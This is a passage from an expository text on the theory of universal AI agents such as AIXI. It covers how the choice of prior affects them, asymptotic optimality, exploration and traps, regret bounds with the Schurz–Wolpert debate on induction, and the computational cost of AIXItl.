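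| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(*m*) + a constant | *m* |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(dogma) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

Here U is the ordinary machine, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on itself.

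A limit on translator length works fairly well against the indifference prior, where the bound in the last column is a million bits for an agent that lives for a million steps. The limit does much less against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes at most 4 extra bits. The other translator can also be short, because a dogma such as "do nothing" has a very short program. A predictor makes at most 4 extra mistakes on a sequence because of those 4 bits, but they can stop an agent from ever acting when it would otherwise have acted well.

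The last row concerns AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that runs a program only after finding a proof that the program doesn't overstate its own value. Leike builds a machine that also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and outputs an impossible value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves exactly like the ordinary one. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never finds the proofs it needs and has no program to run. Because the two machines behave identically, the translator has length zero, and no test of translator length in that direction could detect the problem.

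Leike and Hutter acknowledge that requiring short translators between machines still leaves open which machine to measure from. Making the test stricter would not settle this, because someone who began with a dogmatic machine could apply the same test and accept other machines with short translators to and from it.

Recent work hasn't produced an agreed answer. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, extend AIXI to agents that also predict their own actions. They still acknowledge that a bad universal prior, such as the dogmatic one, can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

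Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate their relative measure of program length with *Hamlet*. "Text of Hamlet" fully describes the play to someone who knows where to find it, but someone without a copy needs the whole text. They prove that another predictor can beat theirs only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. They also suggest that people could agree on a machine that stands out as an obvious choice. This would let researchers compare scores. But the theorem limits only errors in prediction, and an agent with a dogmatic prior can predict everything it sees and still never try the better lever.

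## Whether experience can make up for a bad prior

A defender of a context-free standard could blame AIXI, rather than its dogmatic prior, for never trying the better lever. They could then look for an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior it starts with. If every reasonable agent eventually acted as well as one that knew the environment, the choice of reference machine would matter only early on, and a single standard would apply to all agents in the long run.

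### Optimal in the end

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, state this hope in two precise forms. Both use the gap between the best possible value and the agent's own:

gap_t = V_μ(best | h) − V_μ(π | h)

Here μ is the true environment, *h* is the history before step *t*, and both values count only rewards from step *t* on. "Best" is the policy that someone who knew μ would follow from that point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its gaps up to step *t* shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class.

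In the class of two lever boxes, "left first" meets the strong definition. Its gap in box B is 1/2 at the first pull and 0 afterwards, while the gap of "always left" stays at 1. Another agent might know which lever pays but still pull the wrong one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, this agent's gap returns to at least 1/2 before every mistake, so it fails the strong definition. It still meets the weak one, because its mistakes become rarer and its average gap falls toward 0. By step 1,024 it has made 11 mistakes, and its average gap is about 1%.

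### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. His proof covers every agent that maximises expected value under a fixed prior over a class that large, so choosing a better reference machine doesn't help.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of what goes wrong. A safe lever gives a reward of 1/2 on every pull. A second lever either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the second lever never giving a reward, 1/4 to its rewards starting at the first step, 1/12 to their starting at the second, and ever smaller weights to later steps. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

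At the first step, the agent can try the second lever and go back to the safe one if it fails. This is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from the safe lever alone. But if the agent tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the lever will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the lever starts to give rewards at step 1,000, the agent keeps getting 1/2 when it could get 1.

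Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". His proof shows that it can happen whatever the weights are, because in some environments the agent loses more and more reward by exploring. In Leike's version, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and the other starts a stretch without rewards, which is longer the later it starts. Suppose the agent gave this environment an initial weight of 0.1. The environment is deterministic, so observations that fit it never lower its weight, and the agent can always expect at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from its best policy. If it kept exploring forever, it would also learn to predict the value of exploring, which at step 1,000 is at most 1/1,000. That prediction would eventually fall below 0.05, so the agent must stop exploring at some point. The class also contains an environment that is identical up to then but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for the abandoned action.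 In that environment, the agent's gap stays at 1/2 forever.

### The limits for deterministic agents

Perhaps an agent could overcome a bad prior by exploring more than AIXI does. Lattimore and Hutter asked how much extra exploration can achieve for deterministic policies, which never randomise, in deterministic, computable environments.

They proved that no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function. Suppose the left lever pays 1/2, the right lever pays 0, and each reward counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. Every pull on the right then costs 0.05 of the remaining value. For the gap to shrink to zero, the agent must stop pulling right altogether after some step *T*. But in another computable environment the right lever pays 1 from step *T* onwards. The agent sees the same things in both, so in the second it keeps pulling left and its gap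 stays at 1/2. (Under some discount functions a single pull costs less and less as the agent ages, and the proof then uses long runs of pulls instead.)

The weak definition is easier to meet, because it allows the agent to explore forever as long as the share of its time spent exploring shrinks toward zero. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that meets it under geometric discounting, where each reward counts a fixed fraction of the one before. The policy acts as if the true environment were the first one in a fixed list that fits the history. At step *t* it also has a 1/*t* chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log *t* steps. With logarithms to base 2, such bursts fill about 1% of the time around step 1,000 and 0.002% around step one million. A fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness can replace these random choices.

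A more far-sighted agent can't achieve even weak asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives the reward at step *k* a weight of 1/(*k*(*k*+1)). At any step *t*, half of the remaining weight lies at step 2*t* or later, so the agent looks further ahead as it grows older. To rule out a lever that gives a reward only after a long run of pulls, it has to explore without a break from step *t* to step 2*t*, and do so repeatedly. Each time, it has explored for half of its life so far, so the average gap never settles at zero. Whether weak asymptotic optimality is possible therefore depends on the discount function, which is part of the agent's goal and so part of the context.

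They also show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal over this class. As in Putnam's argument about predictors, a program can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 only for actions the policy would not choose, so the policy gets 0 at every step, although 1 was always available.

### Agents that never quite stop

Lattimore and Hutter later designed BayesExp, which acts like AIXI most of the time. When it expects to learn more than a certain amount by exploring, it ignores rewards for one effective horizon and takes the actions it expects to learn most from. The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that carry nearly all the weight of the discounted rewards. Leike reports that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, even in environments that involve chance, if this horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

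Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In an earlier example, one of two levers always paid 1, depending on the box, a third always paid 0.9, and AIXI pulled the third forever. A Thompson sampler never pulls the third lever, because it isn't the best one in either box. It draws a box, pulls the lever that pays 1 there, and knows which box it has by its next draw. With the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights, its value in the mixture is at most 0.79, compared with AIXI's 0.9, but it eventually gets a reward of 1 at every step.

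A Thompson sampler can also overcome a dogmatic prior. When the threatening environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, about one draw in eleven still comes from the ordinary mixture. If the forbidden lever is the best choice in the sampled environment, the agent pulls it and finds out whether the threat is real.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between the sampler and the optimal policy shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, for any positive prior weights and any discount function. Leike's thesis explains the idea roughly as follows. If an environment predicts more reward than the true one gives, acting on it brings lower rewards than predicted, which reduces its weight. An environment that predicts too little reward can keep its weight for longer, but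 it loses weight whenever the sampler acts on a better draw and gets more reward than that environment predicted. The sampler isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because it can keep making bad mistakes forever, though the probability of one at any given step shrinks to zero.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved strong asymptotic optimality with an agent called Inq. The argument against deterministic policies relied on there being a last exploration. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* will, with probability 1, never stop exploring. On average it explores about 7 times in its first thousand steps and 14 times in its first million. Its chance of exploring at step *t* shrinks to zero as *t* grows, and because value is an expected total, the loss from exploring shrinks too.

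A fixed exploration schedule fails in some computable environments. If a clue is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of explorations at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which totals only 1. Inq instead explores with a probability proportional to what it expects to learn, up to a limit. It considers expeditions of every length, with a total probability of at most 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two steps, 1/12 for three, and so on. At each step it decides again whether to continue. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration fades away.

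| Agent | What it achieves over all computable environments | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Neither strong nor weak asymptotic optimality | – |
| BayesExp | Average gap shrinks to zero | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | Expected gap shrinks to zero | None |
| Inq | Gap itself shrinks to zero | Bounded |

Four years before Inq, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as "impossible" in a table of proposed notions of optimality, citing the 2011 theorem. This is correct for the deterministic policies their paper considers, which fix one action for each history, but wrong for policies that can randomize, at least if the horizon is bounded. Whether randomized policies can be strongly asymptotically optimal with an unbounded horizon remained open, and Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that they cannot. Inq is also incomputable,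 as any strongly asymptotically optimal agent for this class must be, even if it randomizes.

With these agents, experience nearly makes up for a bad prior. Each works with a wide range of priors, including some very bad ones, and in the long run does as well as any agent could from the situation it has reached.

### Two doors

An agent may end up in a bad position that it cannot leave. For example, suppose a corridor has two doors. The left door opens on a room that gives a reward of 1/2 per visit and lets the agent return. The right door leads either to a garden that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a pit that gives 0 at every later step, and the agent cannot leave either one. The pit is a trap, which is a low-reward part of an environment that the agent cannot escape whatever it does later.

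| Policy | Final gap, if garden | Final gap, if pit | Reward per step, if garden | Reward per step, if pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right, sooner or later | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that is sure to become optimal in both cases must open the right-hand door at some point, even if it gives the garden a probability of only 1%, so that opening the door is worth 0.01 and staying on the left is worth 0.5. AIXI with those weights would leave the door shut. If the explorer finds the pit, it becomes optimal at once, because no policy can earn anything there. Cohen and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, an agent that destroys itself on the first step counts as strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose a great deal of reward.

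The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues turns this problem into a general theorem. An event, such as the agent's destruction, is called accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable course of action would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε above zero. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or stops being accessible.

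The proof shows that such an agent tries everything, over and over. Suppose it has jumped off a ledge *n* times without harm or benefit. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives perfect rewards forever after jump *n* + 1. An agent that is sure to succeed in every computable environment must succeed in that one too, so it jumps again, and the same reasoning applies after every jump. If each jump has a 1% chance of killing it, its chance of surviving is 37% for 100 jumps and 0.004% for 1,000.

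The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum. Without this assumption, an agent could get near-perfect rewards and have no reason to keep trying other things. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without it. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the event may remain accessible in situations that recur more and more rarely.

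Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction "incapacitated", because they hold that anything able to act freely in the real world can destroy itself. They mention that mental hospitals regard even a pen as dangerous. This is an interpretation, not part of the proof. If someone bricks up the right-hand door, the agent can no longer reach destruction either, but it is only safer. However, the theorem holds for every event at once, and in a world like ours, blocking every route to destruction would leave an agent able to do very little.

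AIXI stops exploring, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable because further exploration may not be worth the risk. But AIXI judges that risk by its prior, so an agent that stops exploring for this reason still depends on its starting weights.

One proposed compromise, an agent called Mentee, lets a mentor, perhaps a human expert, choose its exploratory actions. If Mentee's horizon is bounded, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero. But its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and it is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor, who may fall short of the best possible policy.

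### Where mistakes can be undone

Experience can make up for a bad prior in some environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Hutter proved that an agent that maximises expected value under its prior, as AIXI does, is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if its effective horizon grows without limit.

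The horizon has to grow so that exploration takes up a negligible share of the agent's future. Suppose that exploring the whole of one such world takes 10,000 steps. That is half the future of an agent that looks 20,000 steps ahead, but only one ten-thousandth for an agent that looks a hundred million steps ahead. If the horizon stays bounded, the share never becomes negligible, and Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can then trap the agent even in these forgiving worlds.

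An agent also loses a smaller share of its value when recovering from a mistake as it ages. Leike discusses a discount function that gives the reward at step *t* a weight of e^(−√t)/√t. Under this function, half of the remaining weight lies within about the next 14 steps at age 100 and within about the next 1,400 at age one million. If an agent would otherwise receive the same reward at every step but misses the next ten rewards while recovering from a wrong turn, it loses about 39% of its value at age 100 but only 0.5% at age one million. If each reward instead counted half as much as the one before, the loss would be 99.9% at any age.

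Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average loss per step shrinks to zero, even counting from the first step, if the loss from past mistakes shrinks to zero over time and the discount function is reasonably well behaved. In the corridor, no agent that can't see behind the door can guarantee this. An agent that opens the door and finds the pit loses half a coin per step forever compared with staying on the left, and one that never opens it loses as much if the garden was there.

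These theorems make the prior unimportant by placing tighter limits on the problem class, which must exclude every environment where a mistake can be permanent, and on the goal, which must have a growing horizon. Broken bones and extinct species suggest that our own world doesn't belong to this class. Hibbard argues that the physical universe never returns exactly to an earlier state, which would also exclude it.

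### A finite life

Asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain any finite stretch of behaviour. An agent could pull levers at random for its first billion steps, then switch to Inq's method, and still be strongly asymptotically optimal. If an agent lives for only a million steps, nothing it does affects whether it meets this definition. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

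Discounting means that the late improvement adds little to an agent's total reward, even if the agent lives forever. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, acting perfectly from step 1,000 onwards adds almost nothing to the total discounted reward as measured from the first step.

A guaranteed speed of learning would make the results more useful, but Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such a large class of environments. The lever that starts giving reward at an unknown step shows why. For any deadline we set for discovering the reward, there are environments where the reward starts only after the deadline. An agent that runs for a million steps must decide how often to test the lever before it has evidence that testing is worthwhile, and the answer depends on how it weights the possible starting dates. Two agents with different weights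 can therefore act differently for all million steps, and no theorem about the limit implies that either is making a mistake.

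## Judging an agent against its rivals

A learner can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best of a fixed list of rivals, whatever happens. This is weaker than a guarantee of the best possible behaviour, but it covers a finite number of rounds and needs no weights on environments. The amount by which the learner falls short of the best rival is its regret.

### Learning from ten forecasters

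Suppose ten forecasters each announce a probability of rain every morning. We hear their forecasts, announce our own, and find out in the evening whether it rained. The day's loss is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% loses 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. We assume nothing about how the weather is determined. An enemy who knows our method may even choose the weather.

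Copying whichever forecaster has the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain, the other always predicts a dry day, and an adversary always picks the weather that the copied forecaster gets wrong. After 100 days, we have been wrong 100 times. Exactly one of the two forecasters is wrong each day, so the better one has been wrong at most 50 times. Any fixed rule that only announces 0% or 100% has the same weakness.

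The remedy is to hedge. The exponential weights method gives each of *N* rivals a weight of 1 at the start, and after each round it multiplies a rival's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a number that sets how fast the method learns. Its forecast is the weighted average of the rivals' forecasts. After *T* rounds, its regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

To prove this, we track the sum of the weights, which starts at *N*. The sum can't end up below the best rival's weight, which is e^(−η × that rival's total loss). Our forecast is an average, so we lose a lot in a round only if the rivals with most of the weight also lose a lot, which shrinks the sum. A short calculation shows that a round in which we lose ℓ multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). So our total loss can't be far above the best rival's, because the sum would then end up below that rival's weight.

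The best choice of η makes the two terms of the bound equal, and their total is then

√((T/2) ln N)

With 10 rivals and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so a rival loses about 13% of its weight for each full unit of loss. Each term is about 17, so the regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 a round. Over 100,000 rounds the bound is about 339, or 0.0034 a round. Extra rivals raise the bound only slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of *N*. With a million rivals instead of ten, the bound for 1,000 rounds rises from 34 to 83.

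For the bound to hold, every loss must lie between 0 and 1, and an averaged forecast must never lose more than the average of the separate losses. Where averaging makes no sense, we can pick a rival at random, using the weights as probabilities. The bound then applies to our expected loss, provided the enemy can't foresee the draw. We also need to know *T* in advance (other versions don't require this, but their bound is somewhat larger), and we must find out after each round how every rival did.

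Wolpert cites a 1997 paper, *How to Use Expert Advice*, as early work in this field.

A guarantee of this kind covers every possible sequence without weighting them, which seems to remove two parts of the context, but it makes the list of rivals matter much more. If all ten forecasters are useless, our forecasts can be nearly as useless and still satisfy the bound.

### Schurz's answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these results to address David Hume's problem of induction, which asks what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. We can't justify induction by its past success, because that argument is itself inductive. Someone who expects every pattern to reverse could equally argue that his method will succeed because it has always failed.

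Schurz starts with what he calls meta-induction, which weights prediction methods by their past success. The regret bound holds on every sequence, so in the long run meta-induction does at least as well as the best method on the list, whether or not the world is orderly. We can prove this without assuming that induction works. Schurz then observes that ordinary induction has so far predicted better than competitors such as crystal-gazing, so meta-induction gives it more weight. In his view, this justification of induction isn't circular, because we had an independent reason to trust meta-induction.

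The list contains only accessible methods, meaning those whose current predictions we can observe or work out and whose success we can record. A crystal-gazer is on the list only if she publishes her forecasts. If she does, and she really can see the future, the meta-inductivist will soon be copying her. Schurz claims only that no accessible method could do much better than meta-induction in the long run, so an inaccessible one still might.

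The bound also does not imply that a method with a good record will keep succeeding. Suppose it rains for 100 days and then stays dry for 100, and the only rivals are "always rain" and "always dry". Exponential weights lose about 4 in the rainy half. They lose about 96 in the dry half, because the learner still gives more weight to "always rain" for its better record. Their regret is only about 0.5, because each rival loses 100 over the whole period. Schurz's argument therefore supports meta-induction as a policy, but gives no reason to believe that the next hundred days will resemble the last hundred.

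### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert objects that meta-induction is one more rule for extending a sequence, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it. If all sequences count equally, it has the same average loss as any other rule. This is correct, and it doesn't contradict the regret bound. We can see how the two fit together by taking every possible sequence of 100 days, with "always rain" and "always dry" as the rivals:

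| Method | Average loss | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast rain | 50 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Always forecast 50% | 50 | 4.0 | 50 |
| Copy the rival with the better record | 50 | 4.0 | 50 |
| Exponential weights | 50 | 4.0 | At most 5.9 |

On most sequences, chance alone makes one of the two rivals better than the other. The better one loses 46 on average and every method loses 50, so every method has an average regret of 4. But "always rain" has zero regret on just over half of the sequences and a large regret on some of the others, while exponential weights has a regret between 0 and 5.9 on all of them.

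Wolpert accepts that such differences exist and calls them head-to-head distinctions. Under the theorems, two methods have the same average performance, but one may still beat the other by a lot on a few sequences and lose to it by a little on many. He denies that this is a reason to prefer either, because under the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory we should choose the method with the lowest expected loss, regardless of how its losses compare with a rival's on individual sequences. He therefore calls Schurz's solution to Hume's problem "ultimately flawed". He also points out that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so a guarantee for a learner that adjusts its weights after every observation gives their practice little support.

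Schurz and a co-author answer that the equal averages come from the weighting. If all sequences count equally, each day's weather is a fair coin toss, whatever happened before. For infinite sequences, this weighting gives probability 1 to worlds where it rains on half the days in no computable pattern, and probability 0 to worlds where meta-induction does better in the long run than a method it dominates. There are infinitely many worlds of the second kind, but they can't affect the average. Schurz and his co-author think a reasonable prior shouldn't rule them out. They add that large losses often matter more than their size suggests, because one very bad run can ruin a forecaster. In that case, the last column of the table counts in favour of hedging.

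Schurz and his co-author also consider giving equal weights to frequencies instead of sequences. Over 20 days there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of rainy and dry days but only 21 possible numbers of rainy days. Unbroken rain has a probability of about one in a million if the sequences have equal weights, but 1 in 21 if the numbers of rainy days do. Under the second weighting, learning from past frequencies works well. Wolpert replies that statistical physics gives equal weights to patterns, not frequencies, and that thousands of experiments have confirmed its predictions. But using past experiments to choose a prior for the future is itself induction, so those experiments can't settle Hume's question. Schurz and his co-author regard both weightings as biased and stress that the regret bound doesn't depend on either.

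Wolpert and Schurz agree about the mathematics but disagree about what should guide a choice between methods. Wolpert would use expected loss, which requires a prior, and he sees no grounds for preferring any method without one. Schurz would use the shortfall against what we could have achieved with the methods we had, which we can limit without a prior. Someone who has to pick a method and has no prior can reasonably use Schurz's criterion, although they can't use it to predict how well they will do.

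### Methods that take a model as input

Schurz's argument is about one learner that combines all accessible methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend each standard method of machine learning separately, by looking at its inputs. A Bayesian method needs a prior as well as data, and a method that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors needs a list of hypotheses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the prior and the list models. No-free-lunch theorems apply to a method and its model together, as one fixed rule, but we can still ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model we give it.

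Cross-validation passes this test. In a simple version, we train *m* candidate algorithms on half of our *n* examples and keep the one with the fewest errors on the other half. If all the examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error rate of the algorithm we keep exceeds the best candidate's by at most √((ln m)/n). With 10 candidates and 1,000 examples, this is about 4.8 percentage points. If the candidates' expected error rates range from 10% to 40%, cross-validation therefore has an expected error rate of at most 14.8%. By the same calculation in reverse, anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the most errors, has an expected error rate of at least 35.2%.

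In the earlier example where anti-cross-validation won, the learner trained only on the ten inputs that differed from all the rest. This violates the condition that training inputs be drawn independently. If the learner had trained on a random sample from a large set of inputs, the sample would have included hardly any of those ten, and cross-validation would have chosen correctly.

The tie between the two methods under equal weights is also compatible with the guarantee. If coin tosses decide all the labels, every candidate is wrong about half the time on new inputs, so it makes no difference whether we end up with the best or the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say they can't imagine a condition under which anyone could prove an interesting guarantee for anti-cross-validation. Wolpert can show that it wins in some worlds, but a user couldn't check whether they were in one of those worlds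 before choosing it.

The model still needs its own justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thinks Hume made a logical slip. Every inductive inference relies on some assumption about the world, but it doesn't follow that they all rely on the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor can assume that this year's patients resemble last year's without assuming that nature as a whole is uniform.

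This makes the demand for justification more manageable but doesn't remove it. The doctor's assumption rests on earlier inferences, which had assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and conclude that machine learning still faces the old problem of induction but doesn't make it worse. They also accept that method and model are harder to separate in deep neural networks, where nobody writes the model down.

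### Every program as a rival

Ebtekar and colleagues adopt Schurz's idea of judging a method only against accessible rivals, and try to apply it to all programs at once. They measure predictions by log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and 0 bits for a correct forecast made with certainty.

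For log loss, an ordinary Bayesian mixture of the rivals is enough to limit how much more loss the agent has than any one of them. If a rival has a starting weight *w*, the mixture gives every sequence at least *w* times the probability the rival gives it. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits above the rival's. With ten equally weighted rivals, the difference is at most about 3.3 bits over any number of rounds.

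But when the rivals are all possible programs, they can't have equal weights, so we again have to decide which programs count as short. Ebtekar and colleagues do this with an "information vantage point", their term for all the information an observer already has. They represent it as a universal computer U whose programs can all consult a store of data *q* while they run. Their predictor, M^q, is Solomonoff induction on this computer.

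Suppose a good weather model takes up 8 million bits. For an observer with an empty store, the model may have a starting weight of about 2^(−8,000,000), so the mixture bound allows the observer to lose up to 8 million bits more than the model. If the model is already in the store and a 200-bit command can find and run it, this extra loss is limited to about 200 bits. But a bigger store doesn't always help. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book but makes none of them more accessible, because the directions to a book's shelf are as long as the book.

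Their main theorem applies to any rival program *p* and any data *x*:

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant

Here I(p : x) is the information that the rival's code *p* contains about the data *x*, beyond what is in *q*. It is defined as the number of bits by which the universal predictor's loss on *x* would fall if we added *p* to the store. With *p* in the store, the predictor could run the rival, so it would do about as well as the rival or better. Therefore, apart from the constant, the rival's lead over M^q can't exceed what M^q would gain from having the rival's code.

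For example, suppose the data are the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses. M^q loses about 1,000 bits. A rival with the results written into its code loses nothing, but its code contains about 1,000 bits of information about the data. Another rival might contain a million random digits that have nothing to do with the tosses. These digits make its code longer but give it no advantage, and the theorem doesn't count them because it counts only information about the data.

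A second theorem shows that a short program can't reliably invent such rivals. If a program of *r* bits generates rivals with the help of coin flips, then whatever the data turn out to be, the rivals contain on average at most about *r* bits of information about the data that isn't already in *q*. The program could print the 1,000 results by luck, but the chance is negligible.

This defence of universal induction puts a context into the definition of the predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the context isn't arbitrary, because nobody chooses a vantage point freely. A program starts with the information its engineer gave it, and the engineer started with information she hadn't chosen either. She can pass on all of it but can't create more. If we compared her program with every program she could have written, we would have to blame her for not writing the future data into it. Comparing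 it only with programs that are short from her vantage point avoids this.

The argument has some force, because defenders of a context-free standard have always allowed rational predictions to depend on evidence, and a vantage point is largely a record of evidence. Two geologists should make different predictions if only one of them has seen the drilling records. But the store also contains languages, software and habits of thought, which can mislead. The theorem implies only that no rival without extra information will do much better than M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean M^q will predict well.

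The choice of U also leaves some freedom, because the hidden constant depends on U. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this choice matters little, since an observer who has a better computer can put a description of it in the store. But a program has to reach the store first, and on the machine described earlier, which copies its input until it reads a thousand 1s in a row, every program that looks something up needs about 1,000 extra bits. They point out that we can choose U so that the constants are small, so someone still has to choose U sensibly.

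M^q is also incomputable, and so is every good approximation to it. By an argument like Putnam's, any computable predictor can have unlimited regret against a rival that takes about as long to run. If that rival is added to the mixture, the new mixture has the same problem with another rival, and adding many of them makes the computation much slower. Ebtekar and colleagues count a program as accessible if it is short, however long it takes to run. M^q isn't accessible in Schurz's sense, because nobody can work out its predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues offer it as a formal ideal and leave aside the trade-off between accuracy and computing time.

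### When actions change what happens next

All these guarantees are for learners that watch a sequence without affecting it. Our forecasts don't change the weather, so we can calculate afterwards exactly how each rival would have done. An agent usually can't do this, because it sees only the results of its own actions. It can partly make up for this by occasionally trying other actions at random, but its regret bound is then larger.

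The problem is harder when today's action affects tomorrow's opportunities. Suppose someone fishes in a pond with either a large net or a small one. After a day with the small net, the pond is full, and the large net would catch 1 basket of fish and the small one 0.6. After a day with the large net, the pond is depleted, and the large net would catch 0.2 baskets and the small one 0.1. The rivals are "always large" and "always small", and the fisher picks between them at random, with probabilities set by exponential weights.

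The large net catches more than the small one on any given day, whatever state the pond is in. Its record is always better, so the fisher uses it more and more, and the daily catch falls towards 0.2 baskets. Using only the small net from the start would have kept the catch at 0.6 baskets a day. Yet the fisher's expected regret over 1,000 days is at most about 19 baskets, because regret compares the two nets each day in the pond as the fisher's past fishing has left it. Measured this way, an agent stuck in a trap adds nothing to its regret.

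To judge the fisher properly, we would have to compare the pond's whole history with what it would have been under another policy. That requires a model of the pond, or repeated trials in ponds that recover. The theorem about M^q doesn't allow this comparison, because it compares predictors on the same data, and two agents that act differently receive different data.

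## Limited computation and agents inside their world

The fisher could work out each day's probabilities on a pocket calculator, but AIXI can't run on any computer, so no physical agent can follow the standard it sets. An agent can at most approximate AIXI, and how well it does so depends on the machine and the time available.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI isn't even computable in the limit. No program can revise its guesses about AIXI's next action so that they eventually settle on the right one in every situation. Ties are one obstacle, because when two actions have exactly the same value, a program may keep changing its estimate of which is better forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, but it still has to act without knowing whether its guesses have settled.

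AIXI's optimality also ignores computing time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of a message encrypted with the product of two large primes. A short program can decrypt the message by trying every candidate prime, so AIXI has very little to learn. But if each prime has 300 digits, the program may have to try about 10^300 candidates. AIXI's score depends only on rewards per step of interaction, and any amount of computing can take place between two steps. Hutter considers this separation of data from computing time one of his key insights. It simplifies the theory, but a policy that needs 10^300 operations gets the same score as one that earns the same rewards and answers immediately.

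### What AIXItl beats, and at what cost

Hutter designed AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI mentioned earlier, to deal with this. It chooses among programs that output two things at each step, an action and a claim about how much reward they will earn. It works as follows:

1. Before the first step, it goes through every string of a fixed length and keeps those that prove, for some program, that the program never claims more than its expected reward in AIXI's mixture.
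2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for at most *t* units of time. A program that runs over has its claim set to 0.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that meets the limits on program length, computation time and proof length. The theorem ranks programs by the reward they can be proved to earn, not the reward they would actually earn. Suppose one program would earn 0.7 and can be proved to earn at least 0.7, while another would earn 0.9 but can only be proved to earn at least 0.4. AIXItl follows the first, which is consistent with the theorem even though the second would earn more.

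Hutter acknowledges this gap. He doubts that very capable programs could produce good actions without something like a justification, but accepts that they might not be able to turn that justification into a provable estimate in reasonable time. He also notes that AIXItl can switch programs between steps, so one program may have to continue a plan that another started.

The time per step grows in proportion to 2^*l* × *t*. With *l* = 100 bits, enough for about twelve letters of text, and *t* = one second per program, a single step could take 4 × 10^22 years. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the setup requires about 10^307 operations.

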